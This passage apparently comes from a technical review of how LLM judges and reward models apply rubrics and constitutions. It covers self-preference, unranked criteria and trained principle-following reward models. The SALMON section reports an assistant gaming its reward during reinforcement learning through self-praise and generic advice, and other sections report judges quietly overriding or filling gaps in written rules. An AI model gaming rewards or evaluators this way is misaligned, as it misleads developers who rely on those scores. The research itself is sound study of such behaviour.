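| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

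All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six both raised the scores of selections labeled as their own and lowered the scores of those labeled as another model's. Only the increase was reliable for Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only the decrease was reliable for GPT-5.5.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals, after another model rewrote them all in one style. Labeling proposals as the judge's own raised overall scores by about 0.20 on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Judges may therefore associate their own work with particular strengths and weaknesses, not just with being good.

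Most benchmarks don't tell the judge who wrote a response, so these effects won't appear there unless the judge can work it out from the text. They matter more in systems where a model reviews and revises its own drafts, because the prompt usually makes clear whose draft it is.

### What a rubric could remove

If authorship is the cause, a better rubric may not help much. Chae and colleagues gave their judges a rubric with four criteria and score descriptions, and the label still changed the verdicts. A developer can hide the author's name, but can't easily remove every clue to who wrote the text. Feuer and colleagues' audit doesn't show whether telling a judge not to favor its own style has any effect.

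A preference for familiar wording should be easier to remove. How natural a sentence sounds is irrelevant to a criterion such as "no commas", and the ratios on IFEval were mostly close to 1. But on HealthBench, where many criteria need interpretation, self-preference didn't clearly depend on whether a criterion concerned accuracy, completeness or following instructions. It was stronger in some types of conversation, such as emergency referrals, where the odds of a judge overrating its own response were about twice as high. The subject of the conversation may therefore matter more than how the criteria are worded.

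The judge may also share the beliefs and tastes of the model that wrote the response, because they are the same model. For example, a model that misunderstands a problem may write a program that mishandles empty lists. When it later judges whether the program passes a test with an empty list, it will probably misunderstand the problem in the same way and mark the test as passed, even if it doesn't recognize the program as its own. Family preference fits this explanation well. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-120B's ratio was 5.97 for its own programs but 8.95 for GPT-5's, although GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot.

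Shared training also seems to narrow the gap. Chen and colleagues trained two pretrained models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, on the same example conversations. The gap fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen, presumably because the two models came to write and judge more alike.

A clearer rubric can't correct a shared mistake, because the judge already knows what the criterion says and is wrong about the program. The judge needs outside information, such as an official answer or the result of running the test. In Chae and colleagues' blind test, each judge scored combinations that it had picked as the most useful for a story and didn't reliably favor them, which is some evidence against shared taste. But that task had no right answer, so the result provides little evidence about code or medical advice.

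Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a judge two programs with the same bug, one that it wrote and one that another model wrote. If the judge passes both equally often, the cause is a shared mistake. If it passes its own more often, they could have a third model rewrite its program. If the advantage then disappears, that would point to wording or recognition.

The cause also determines which labels are at risk. In Bai and colleagues' procedure, one model writes both responses in a pair, so a preference for one author's responses can't favor either. But a preference for a kind of response, such as the short refusal in the wifi example, can still decide the label.

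## When the written principles do not settle the choice

When a rubric asks for both brevity and completeness but doesn't rank them, a judge can use its own default to choose between them without disobeying the rubric. Making the judge more obedient doesn't help, because the rubric gives it no ranking to follow.

### A rubric that supports either response

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and notes that walking is free. Response B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four unranked pass-or-fail criteria.

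| Criterion | Response A | Response B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting and loses by the same margin under the second. The rubric allows both weightings, so a judge that picks either response is relying on something beyond the rubric.

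The general test is whether every allowed weighting favors the same response. Let $x_k$ be +1 if criterion $k$ favors A, −1 if it favors B, and 0 if the responses are equal on it. Let $W$ be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The rubric supports A only if

$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0,$$

and it supports B only if the maximum of the same sum is below zero. In the travel example, A's lead can be anything from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric supports neither response.

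Many rubrics give no weights at all. If every criterion counts for something, the test then reduces to the Pareto rule: a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. With $d$ criteria there are $3^d$ possible patterns of advantages, and the rule leaves

$$3^d - 2 \cdot 2^d + 1$$

of them in conflict. That is 2 of 9 patterns for two criteria and 180 of 243 (74%) for five. Adding criteria to a rubric can therefore make it less decisive, although a developer might expect the opposite.

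Principles conflict less often on real responses than these counts suggest, because a good response tends to be better in several ways at once. In the HUMAINE dataset, people compared responses on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. One response won outright under the Pareto rule in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons.

A developer can settle more pairs by limiting the weights. Suppose each of four criteria must have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. A response that is better on three criteria and worse on one leads by at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so it always wins. The travel example remains undecided, because A's two criteria could have a combined weight anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. If the developer instead requires a weight of at least 0.30 for each of A's two criteria, A always wins by at least 0.20.

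On HUMAINE, limiting the weights to between 0.20 and 0.40 settled another 2.5% of comparisons. Where people had chosen an overall winner, their choice differed from the weighted result in 3.9% of these newly settled cases, compared with 0.9% of cases where one response won outright. So people usually chose the response that was ahead on three of the four criteria, though some may have liked a response overall and then rated it higher on most criteria. A judge that counted criteria whenever the rubric left the choice open would therefore agree with people most of the time, and checking it against human labels wouldn't show that the rubric hadn't settled those cases.

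### Picking a winner when the rule forbids it

To test whether judges respect these limits, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench from simple questions, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger. A program checks each response on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, word limit and the use of a required word. In the main test, the judge received only the result on each criterion (for example, "same, A only, same, B only, same"), not the responses themselves.

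The prompt contained a rule for every case. If only one response had any advantages, the judge had to choose it. If the responses were equal on everything, it had to answer "equal". If each had an advantage, it had to answer "underdetermined". The judge was not allowed to use weights, priorities or majority voting, so choosing a winner when each response had an advantage broke the rule.

The researchers tested six open-weight judges with reasoning turned off. All six were right on all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 equal pairs, so they could apply most of the rule. On the 1,345 conflicts, they chose a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of cases. The researchers then swapped the two responses and ran the judges again.

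| Judge | Conflicts with a winner, original order | Same response chosen in both orders | First-listed response chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81.1%) | 176 | 766 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (25.7%) | 72 | 78 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22.4%) | 165 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (17.6%) | 62 | 11 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10.4%) | 102 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (8.8%) | 0 | 0 |

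Only about a quarter of the original choices (577 of 2,233) stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. Much of GLM-4-9B's high rate comes from position bias, since it chose whichever response came first on 766 pairs. Mistral-Small-24B chose a winner only when the response listed first was also ahead on more criteria.

All 577 stable choices went to the response that was ahead on more criteria, even though the prompt forbade deciding by majority. None of the 518 conflicts in which each response was ahead on the same number of criteria produced a stable choice. The judges seem to have fallen back on counting criteria. They couldn't have preferred correctness to brevity, because they saw no criterion names.

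Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. The researchers gave three judges (Qwen3-8B, EXAONE-4.0-32B and the newer Qwen3.8-27B) all 180 possible conflict patterns in several formats, in both orders and with repeated runs. With reasoning on, the judges broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. Qwen3-8B missed one entry, and EXAONE identified a four-to-one conflict but chose the majority's winner. With reasoning off, they broke the rule 2,075 times (21%). With reasoning on, they also got all 3,402 control items right, so they weren't answering "underdetermined" to everything.

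Without reasoning, the format of the evidence also mattered a lot. Qwen3-8B chose a winner on 79% of conflicts when the results appeared as a list of words, but on only 8% when they were in a table. A firm preference for majority voting shouldn't depend this much on layout. The rule-breaking looks more like errors in applying the rule, which a few hundred words of reasoning can fix.

A judge usually has to read the responses and find the conflict itself, which is harder. The researchers tested this on 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders, with the same rule in the prompt. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B chose a winner in 84 of the 400 trials and Qwen3.8-27B in 31. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model from OpenAI, never chose one.

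### Picking a winner when there is no rule

Pan and colleagues then gave GPT-6.1-sol the same 400 presentations without the rule. This time they asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall verdict. The model could include an explanation and could still answer "underdetermined."

GPT-6.1-sol now chose a winner in 176 of the 400 cases (44%), although its own comparisons showed a conflict in all 400. In 119 of those 176 cases (29.8% of the 400), it gave no reason why some criteria should outweigh others. It gave a reason in 52, most often that the winner was ahead on more criteria. The other five were ambiguous.

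The prompt contained no rule for conflicts, so all 176 verdicts are gap-filling rather than rule-breaking. A developer can see what the judge added, and disagree with it, in the 52 cases with a stated reason. In the 119 cases without one, the verdict looks as if it came from the rubric, which Pan and colleagues call "silent value completion".

The prompt with the rule also allowed no explanation, so the change in output format may have contributed to the result. But a difference between 0 and 176 verdicts is probably too large for the format alone to explain.

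The pattern of choices indicates how GPT-6.1-sol filled the gap.

| Criteria favoring each response | Presentations | Winner chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5.4% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8.3% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66.0% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83.3% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83.3% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 95.8% |

When one response was ahead on more criteria, GPT-6.1-sol either chose that response or did not choose a winner. It behaved roughly as if all five criteria had equal weight, and it chose a winner more often when the lead was larger. Equal weighting is reasonable, but it would produce wrong labels for a developer who considers correctness far more important than the word limit.

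GPT-6.1-sol declined to choose a winner on more than half of these conflicts, but many labeling prompts don't make declining easy. The six open-weight judges also judged a subset of 849 conflicts using an ordinary prompt to pick the better response overall, with A, B or a tie allowed. They chose a winner in 97% to 100% of cases. If a prompt allows only A or B, as in Bai and colleagues' procedure, the judge has to choose a winner even when the principles don't settle the choice.

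TradeoffBench responses are artificial, so the researchers also used 73 pairs of ordinary chatbot responses from the MultiPref dataset. Four people compared each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and all four agreed on which response was better on each criterion. Without a rule for conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner on 36 of the 37 conflicts it found and stated a reason in 29 of them. With the rule, it chose no winner on 38 conflicts. It therefore filled gaps in the principles more often on realistic responses than on artificial ones, but was more open about doing so.

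### Conflicts that the judge does not see

A judge can also choose an unsupported winner because it reads the responses differently from people. On 23 of the MultiPref pairs, all four people found a conflict between the criteria, so the correct answer under the Pareto rule was "underdetermined". With that rule in the prompt and reasoning on, the judges still chose a winner in many of the usable outputs: 16 of 45 for GPT-6.1-sol, 25 of 46 for Qwen3-8B, 35 of 46 for Qwen3.8-27B and 25 of 29 for Qwen3.5-9B.

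All of these verdicts followed correctly from the judge's own comparisons. For example, the people might have found A more helpful and B more truthful, while the judge found A more helpful and the two equally truthful. The judge's comparisons then settled the choice, and its verdict followed the rule.

A judge's default could still affect the result under this rule. If the judge favors one response, it might mark that response as at least equal on every criterion, and the rule would then pick it. GPT-6.1-sol probably didn't do this to get around the rule, because it reported almost the same number of conflicts when it was given the rule (38) as when it wasn't (37). But a general preference for one response, of the kind that Feuer and colleagues' audit points to, could distort its comparisons in both settings.

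The four human raters didn't always agree on how to resolve the conflicts either. On 7 of the 23 pairs, some chose A overall and others chose B, so there is no single human answer to compare the judge's choice with.

### A constitution and the model that applies it

A constitution may leave more choices unsettled than a rubric, because its principles are general and often apply to only some of the responses. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studies constitutions extracted from preference data with the method of Findeis and colleagues. To use a constitution, a model first applies each principle to a pair of responses and votes for A, B or "not applicable". An "executor" then turns the constitution into one verdict.

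The executor can be a language model that reads all the principles and chooses, which is how AI judges normally work, or a fixed formula that combines the votes, such as a majority vote or a priority vote. In a priority vote, the applicable principle with the best record on the training data decides. The researchers ran the comparison on three preference datasets with six models, using constitutions of 30 principles.

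With the same principles, the AI judge and the majority vote gave the same verdict on 73.4% of pairs. The AI judge matched the original preference labels 64.5% of the time and the majority vote 60.7%, so they would agree on only about 53% of pairs if their errors were unrelated. The additional agreement must come from the principles or the model's general reading of the responses.

Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise rather than a result of how the judge weighs the principles. Comparing the majority vote with the priority vote gives a cleaner measure, because both use exactly the same votes. They agreed on 83.4% of pairs, so the method of combining the votes alone changed the verdict on about one pair in six.

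A constitution can also fail to settle a pair because very few of its principles apply. The average principle applied to between 7% and 26% of the training pairs, depending on the model and dataset. If only two of the 30 principles apply to an essay question and they favor different responses, the majority vote is tied and defaults to response A. An AI judge in the same position will choose using criteria that aren't in the constitution.

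The researchers then filtered out weak principles and had a model rewrite the mediocre ones. Agreement between the AI judge and the majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, and the gap in accuracy shrank from 3.8 points to 0.9. Many of the rewritten principles contain exceptions, such as a preference for complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Such exceptions settle trade-offs in the text, which may partly explain why the judge's own contribution shrank.

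With the original principles, the AI judge beat the majority vote partly by adding criteria or priorities that were not in the text. A developer who credited that accuracy to the constitution would overestimate how much the text contributed. Clifford and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a constitution and the AI judge that applies it as one system.

Clifford and colleagues prove that it can be impractical to write down a judge's way of combining principles as a short set of if-then rules. A priority vote over $d$ principles needs a decision tree with only $2d+1$ endpoints, but an exact majority vote needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$. For 29 principles, that is 59 endpoints against at least 16,384. If a judge weighs many minor considerations at once, a few priorities can only approximate its method, while a set of weights describes it much more compactly.

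Different models can also disagree about what a principle means. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined ones. The same model agreed with itself on repeated runs 80.5% of the time. So the models read principles differently, but much of their disagreement would also occur between repeated runs of one model.

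The gap also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 79.9% of votes under the original principles, almost as often as one model agrees with itself, while GPT-5.4-nano agreed with the other models only 65% to 67% of the time. The gap may therefore come mostly from weaker models, at least for short principles like these.

### Similar observations, different weights

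Both studies suggest that a judge's verdict depends on how it reads the responses and how much weight it gives to what it finds. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two factors using 21 judges and 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each judge chose an overall winner for every pair. In separate queries, it also identified which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, warmth, conciseness and factual accuracy.

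In one case, 19 judges compared two home-workout plans. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer on insight found A more insightful. But 8 of the 19 judges chose A as the better response and 11 chose B.

Across the dataset, two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. Cao and colleagues conclude that judges observe largely the same things and that their overall disagreement often comes from different priorities.

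The 85.9% figure depends heavily on which comparisons are counted. It covers 19 judges, leaving out two small models with severe position bias. It also includes only attributes on which each judge's answer stayed the same when the response order was swapped, which was 22% of the comparisons where the judges chose different winners. With a single reading of each pair, agreement falls to 69.5%. If "no clear difference" counts as an answer, the judges agree slightly less on attributes than on overall winners, after correcting for chance. The judges also gave their overall verdicts in only one order, so some of the disagreements about winners may be noise or position bias. The claim that judges observe the same things therefore holds for clear differences between responses but is much weaker for subtle ones.

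Agreement was also lower on some of the most important attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on the correctness of the final answer. A judge may prefer one response simply because it rates the other as wrong.

To estimate priorities, the researchers fitted a model that predicts each judge's overall choices from its attribute comparisons:

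$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ chooses A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_j + \sum_k w_{jk} d_{jk})}}.$$

Here $d_{jk}$ is +1 if judge $j$ found more of attribute $k$ in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if its answer wasn't clear. The weight $w_{jk}$ is how much attribute $k$ affects judge $j$'s choice, and $b_j$ is the judge's constant lean toward A or B.

In the workout example, this can lead judges that agree on the facts to favor different plans. Suppose only insight (+1) and specificity (−1) matter, and $b_j$ is zero. A judge with invented weights of 0.5 for insight and 0.8 for specificity gets a sum of −0.3, which gives it a 43% chance of choosing A. A judge with weights of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a sum of +0.5 and a 62% chance.

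Each judge's fitted weights were very stable, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99 when the researchers estimated them from different halves of the data. The average correlation between judges was only 0.61. It was still only 0.58 when the researchers fitted every judge's choices to the same set of attribute comparisons, so the differences between judges don't just reflect different readings of the responses. For example, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

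### Changing the weights directly

If judges differ mainly in their priorities, a developer could keep their observations and replace the weights. Cao and colleagues did this by fitting new weights for each dataset to its reference labels, which came from people, AI systems or benchmark answers. On held-out pairs, average agreement with these labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one benchmark with unusually obvious style differences reduced the average gain to 4.0 points.

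The researchers compared this with putting a rubric in the prompt. For each judge and dataset, they picked the six attributes with the largest fitted weights, listed them as criteria in a rubric, and separately refitted the weights using only those six. The table gives agreement with the reference labels.

| Judge | Unchanged | Rubric with six criteria | Six fitted weights | All 87 fitted weights |
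|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 72.0% |

The rubric improved all four judges, so they did use it. Fitted weights did better than the rubric for three of the judges and equally well for Qwen3.5-27B. The comparison was uneven because the rubric listed the criteria but left the judge to decide their relative importance, which the fitted weights included. The result is good evidence that an unranked rubric leaves out useful information, but it isn't evidence that judges would ignore priorities if the rubric included them.

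The rubric also moved the judges' weights toward the target weights, but not reliably. The researchers refitted each judge's weights from its verdicts under the rubric and scored their similarity to the target weights, with 100 being a perfect match. The score rose from 51 to 72 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 60 to 74 for Qwen3.5-9B. It barely changed for Llama 4 Scout (70 to 72) and fell for Qwen3.5-4B (59 to 54), although that judge's accuracy improved. Developers therefore can't assume that a list of criteria has given a judge the intended priorities.

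Replacing the weights requires labels that already reflect the developer's standard. With 32 labels per dataset, it helped two of the four judges and slightly hurt the other two, while 256 labels helped all four. Fine-tuning on the full training set worked better than replacing the weights for three of the four judges, probably because a single set of weights can't represent priorities that change from one question to the next.

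### A default as a judge's own weights

On this account, a judge's default is the set of weights it uses when the prompt doesn't supply any. A preference for long responses is a positive weight on length or detail, and a preference for Markdown is a positive weight on formatting. The default verdict is the response that scores higher when the judge applies these weights to what it sees in each.

This also gives a precise way to separate overriding the rubric from filling its gaps. The rubric settles a pair when every weighting it allows favors the same response. If the judge's own weights are among those allowed, it can't contradict the rubric on settled pairs, and its weights decide only the pairs the rubric leaves open. If its weights fall outside the allowed set, it can override the rubric on settled pairs.

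In the travel example, a judge that puts most of its weight on brevity and on choosing one option, as in the second weighting, picks Response B. Under the original rubric, its default weights only fill a gap. If the developer adds a rule that the number of options and the cost must each have a weight of at least 0.30, the rubric requires Response A. A judge that keeps its old weights will still pick B, so its default now overrides the rubric.

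The fitted weights predicted about 82% of the judges' overall choices in Cao and colleagues' data. The rest may reflect noise, changing priorities or qualities not on the list of 87. Judges may also assess the same quality differently, as they did with factual accuracy.

Differences in how the criteria are read can matter a great deal, at least among people. Pan and colleagues used the MultiPref ratings to predict each person's overall choice with the Pareto rule. With the person's own ratings on the three criteria, the rule predicted the opposite of the person's choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases. With the average ratings of the other three people, it predicted the opposite in 28.8%. The rule was the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the ratings.

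Some of that gap may exist because people give higher ratings to the response they already prefer, which would make their ratings look more predictive than they are. But a developer who replaces only the judge's weights would still be using its ratings, including any distorted by its general preference for one response. This is least worrying for a criterion such as a word limit, which a program can check, and most worrying for one such as helpfulness, where the rating is already close to an overall verdict.

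## What makes a judge follow the written text

If a judge's default is a set of weights on qualities such as brevity or detail, written principles work by changing those weights. The principles can fail for three reasons. The default may be too strong, as it was for the safety judges that changed few verdicts under a new policy until the researchers renamed the classes "1" and "2". The text may leave a gap, as when a rubric asks for brevity and completeness without ranking them. Or the judge may be too weak to apply the text, like the small judge that got about 40% of ordinary medical verdicts wrong. A fix for one problem may not help with the others.

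### Sensitive to wording but not to meaning

The rubric's wording does affect verdicts, sometimes in ways nobody intended. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a paper listed for ICLR 2026 (a machine-learning conference), describes rubric edits that look like natural refinements and leave the criteria intact. Judges using the edited rubrics did as well on benchmarks as before, so the edits would pass a standard check. But accuracy fell by up to 27.9% in the target domain, where the developer would use the rubric. The shifts went in a consistent direction, so they weren't just noise. Models trained on these judges' labels picked up the same bias.

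A shift like this can go unnoticed on a benchmark that contains few of the pairs the edit affects. In an invented example, a developer changes "explains the answer clearly" to "explains the answer clearly and thoroughly". The new word makes the judge favor detail slightly more, so it now misjudges 70% of the pairs where a shorter response is better, all of which it used to judge correctly. If such pairs make up a share $c$ of the data, accuracy falls by $0.7c$. The drop is 3.5 percentage points on a benchmark where $c$ is 5%, which is easy to overlook, but 28 points on a company's text-message replies, where $c$ might be 40%. The developer could catch this by comparing verdicts before and after the edit on pairs from the target domain.

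A judge is sensitive to a text if changing the words changes its verdicts. It is faithful if its verdicts change when the meaning requires it and otherwise stay the same. Language models respond to every part of a prompt, including parts that contain no rules, so a judge can easily be sensitive without being faithful. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, splitting a rubric for news summaries into a list of sub-criteria lowered the agreement among five judges from 0.577 to 0.556, where 1 is perfect agreement. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports a larger effect from tests at the Collective Intelligence Project. Judges scored an item 1.68 on average for the presence of sexism on a scale from 1 to 5. The same item averaged 3.17 on a scale from A to E, presumably after the letters were converted to numbers.

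### Training a reward model to read principles

A strong default comes from training, so one remedy is further training on examples where the correct label depends on the written principles. In Bai and colleagues' procedure, the reward model does not receive the constitution as input. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave their reward model the principles along with each response, so that a developer could change the rewards by editing the principles.

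The training data came from a language model that compared pairs of responses under one principle at a time. The score for each principle was the gap between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B", averaged over both response orders. Each training example used a few randomly drawn principles, some of them reversed, and the principle with the largest gap decided the label.

In one worked example, Response A scores 2 for concision, 3 for ethics and 6 for specificity, while Response B scores 1, 5 and 5. B wins because its 2-point lead on ethics is larger than A's 1-point lead on each of the other two. If the example uses the reversed ethics principle, the same gap favors A, and the label becomes A.

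A reward model that ignores the principles can't predict these labels, because the same two responses can receive either label depending on the principles. The method therefore directly counters a strong default. When principles conflict, the label always follows the one on which the responses differ most clearly, which a developer who cares much more about ethics than concision might not want.

During reinforcement learning, the assistant picked up habits that earned high rewards without improving its answers. It gave general advice instead of concrete solutions, praised its own responses, and kept teaching after solving the problem, for example by adding a similar worked exercise. Sun and colleagues wrote one extra principle against each habit and kept the same reward model.

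The principle against self-praise was tested on human-labeled pairs of responses. A sentence calling the response helpful, accurate and safe was added, apparently to the worse response in each pair. The table shows how often the reward model's choice matched the human labels.

| Principles in the reward model's input | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
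| None (before training on principles) | 71.8% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| Helpfulness | 72.1% | 64.1% | 17.3% |
| Safety | 59.2% | 71.2% | 15.0% |
| Against habits such as self-praise | 69.8% | 66.9% | 89.8% |

With the helpfulness principles, the reward model chose the self-praising response more than 80% of the time. The added principles reversed this preference and lowered the model's score on ordinary helpfulness pairs by about two points. A reward model that ignored self-praise would score about 70% on the altered pairs. This one scored 89.8%, so it counted self-praise against a response, as the principle required.

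In the first row, the reward model was much less susceptible to self-praise before it was trained on principles, so the training seems to have made this weakness worse. The weakness may have come from the labels, since the language model that produced them agreed with the human labels on only 19% to 20% of the altered pairs when the researchers prompted it directly. A reward model trained this way learns to follow principles roughly as well as its labeler did, and it also learns the labeler's mistakes.

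Sun and colleagues also controlled length outside the principles, adding a bonus for longer responses to general questions and a penalty for longer responses to reasoning questions. The finished assistant's MT-Bench score rose from 6.91 to 7.37 during reinforcement learning, but GPT-4 was the judge, so the length bonus may account for part of the gain. When they trained a model with different sets of principles, its behavior moved slightly in the expected direction. On a multiple-choice test, principles about harmlessness raised the harmlessness score from 0.91 to 0.93, and principles about honesty raised the honesty score from 0.77 to 0.80.

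### Principles that the reward model has not seen

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested in *RewardAnything* whether this ability carries over to new principles. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark called RABench.

Their reward model, built on the open model Qwen3-8B, reads a principle, a prompt and a list of responses. It reasons about them, scores each one and ranks them all. During training, it produces several evaluations of the same list, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. The reward for an evaluation is

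$$r = 0.15\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.85\, r_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

The first term rewards a complete and consistent output, and the second rewards agreement with a reference ranking. Larger ranking mistakes lower the second term more. For example, if the reference scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two responses lowers it more than swapping the last two.

Four AI judges (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) produced the reference rankings for RABench, and an algorithm kept the orderings that most of them supported. Two people then checked each ranking, and the researchers kept only the 1,002 that both accepted, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

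The researchers also used the hard pairs from another benchmark, RM-Bench, in which a correct but concise response is paired with a wrong but detailed and well-formatted one. For these pairs, they gave the models a principle that put accuracy ahead of length and presentation.

| Model | RABench, all pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 69.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% | 84.4% |
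| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| FsfairX (ordinary reward model) | 71.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| GRM (ordinary reward model) | 64.8% | 49.4% |
| Skywork (ordinary reward model) | 63.0% | 52.6% |

On RABench, the 8-billion-parameter RewardAnything model almost matched GPT-4.1. Both had an advantage, since GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges behind the reference rankings, and RewardAnything's training labels came from a similar process without the human check. RewardAnything could therefore have learned the labelers' general taste instead of the principles. This is unlikely, because when the researchers left the principles out of both training and use, accuracy was only 67.4%, lower than before training. But the model may still have learned how those judges tend to interpret a principle, and people might interpret it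 differently.

If the 67.4% reflects the trained model's default, about a third of the pairs are conflict cases. RewardAnything was wrong on 18.1% of all pairs, so it followed its default on at most 56% of the conflict cases. The true figure is probably well below that, because some of its errors must have been on other pairs.

The hard pairs, where presentation works against the correct response, show more clearly whether a judge follows the written principle over a strong default for length and formatting. The three ordinary reward models in the table scored 87% to 91% on the easy pairs and about 50% on the hard ones. The principle in their prompt didn't help, probably because their training had never required them to read one. GPT-4.1 dropped from 85.7% to 69.5%, and RewardAnything dropped from 89.4% to 84.4%.

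Examples with principles aren't enough without a suitable training method. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy on RABench fell to 62.3%, and they suspect that it memorized the examples. Turning off reasoning in the finished model lowered its accuracy to 73.9%, so applying an unfamiliar principle seems to require some reasoning.

A judge's written principle can also have the intended effect on a model trained with its rewards. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts with RewardAnything as the only source of rewards, using one long principle about refusing harmful requests gently and answering safe ones. After training, the model wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests, still refused unsafe ones at a high rate, and offered an alternative in more of its refusals.

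### Saying which criterion wins

A developer can fix an unranked rubric by stating which criteria take priority. Yu and colleagues tested several wordings of a principle on the hard RM-Bench pairs. RewardAnything scored 82.5% when told to judge only accuracy and 81.6% when told to consider length only if accuracy was equal. It scored notably lower when told to give length and accuracy equal importance.

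Yu and colleagues attribute the drop in score to confusion about unclear priorities, but the equal-importance principle also describes short responses as the worst. The correct response in a hard pair is the short one, so a reward model that followed this text exactly would get many of the pairs wrong. The lower score may therefore be evidence that the model followed the text.

The same applies to another of their results. Telling the judge that good responses should be "accurate and detailed" sometimes worked worse than telling it only to prefer good responses. They conclude that listing goals without explaining how to combine them can hurt. But in every hard pair, one of the two goals favors the wrong response, while the vague principle leaves the model to its default, which may favor accuracy.

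The most effective of these wordings added rules for combining the goals, including that a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one. This closes the gap completely because the rule decides exactly the kind of pair being tested. A developer has to know which conflicts will occur before writing such a rule. Cao and colleagues' method of fitting new weights fills the same gap but requires labels instead of rules.

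### Letting the judge write the rubric

Without a rubric, a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call this "situational preference". They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. They measured the share of pairs on which a judge's preference changed with the order, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

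When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, which made them similar in quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25% of pairs and the chat version of GPT-5 on 44%. Having a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to all fifteen pairs reduced the first measure by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a 16.1% reduction would lower an inconsistency rate of 40% to about 34%.

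Here the judge fills the gap itself and then sticks to its choice. This makes its verdicts more consistent but not closer to the developer's standard, because the criteria are the judge's own. A judge that always chose the longer answer would score perfectly on both measures. The method is more useful if the developer reads and corrects the rubric before judging starts, since the rubric makes the judge's assumptions visible.

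Judges trained specifically for evaluation were usually more consistent too. M-Prometheus-7B was inconsistent on 53% of the difficult pairs, compared with 82% for the model it was built on, but JudgeLRM-3B was 10% worse than its base model. Such training can make a weak judge more consistent, but a consistent judge may still apply the wrong standard.

### Clearer wording and agreement with people

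If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. *Agreement Without Alignment* uses this idea to repair rubrics without human labels. Five judges applied each sub-criterion to a small set of examples, and a language model rewrote the sub-criteria that caused the most disagreement. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other sub-criteria.

The table gives the results on SummEval. Agreement between judges is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Agreement with experts is Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly the judges and the experts rank the summaries.

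| Rubric | Agreement between judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed sub-criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
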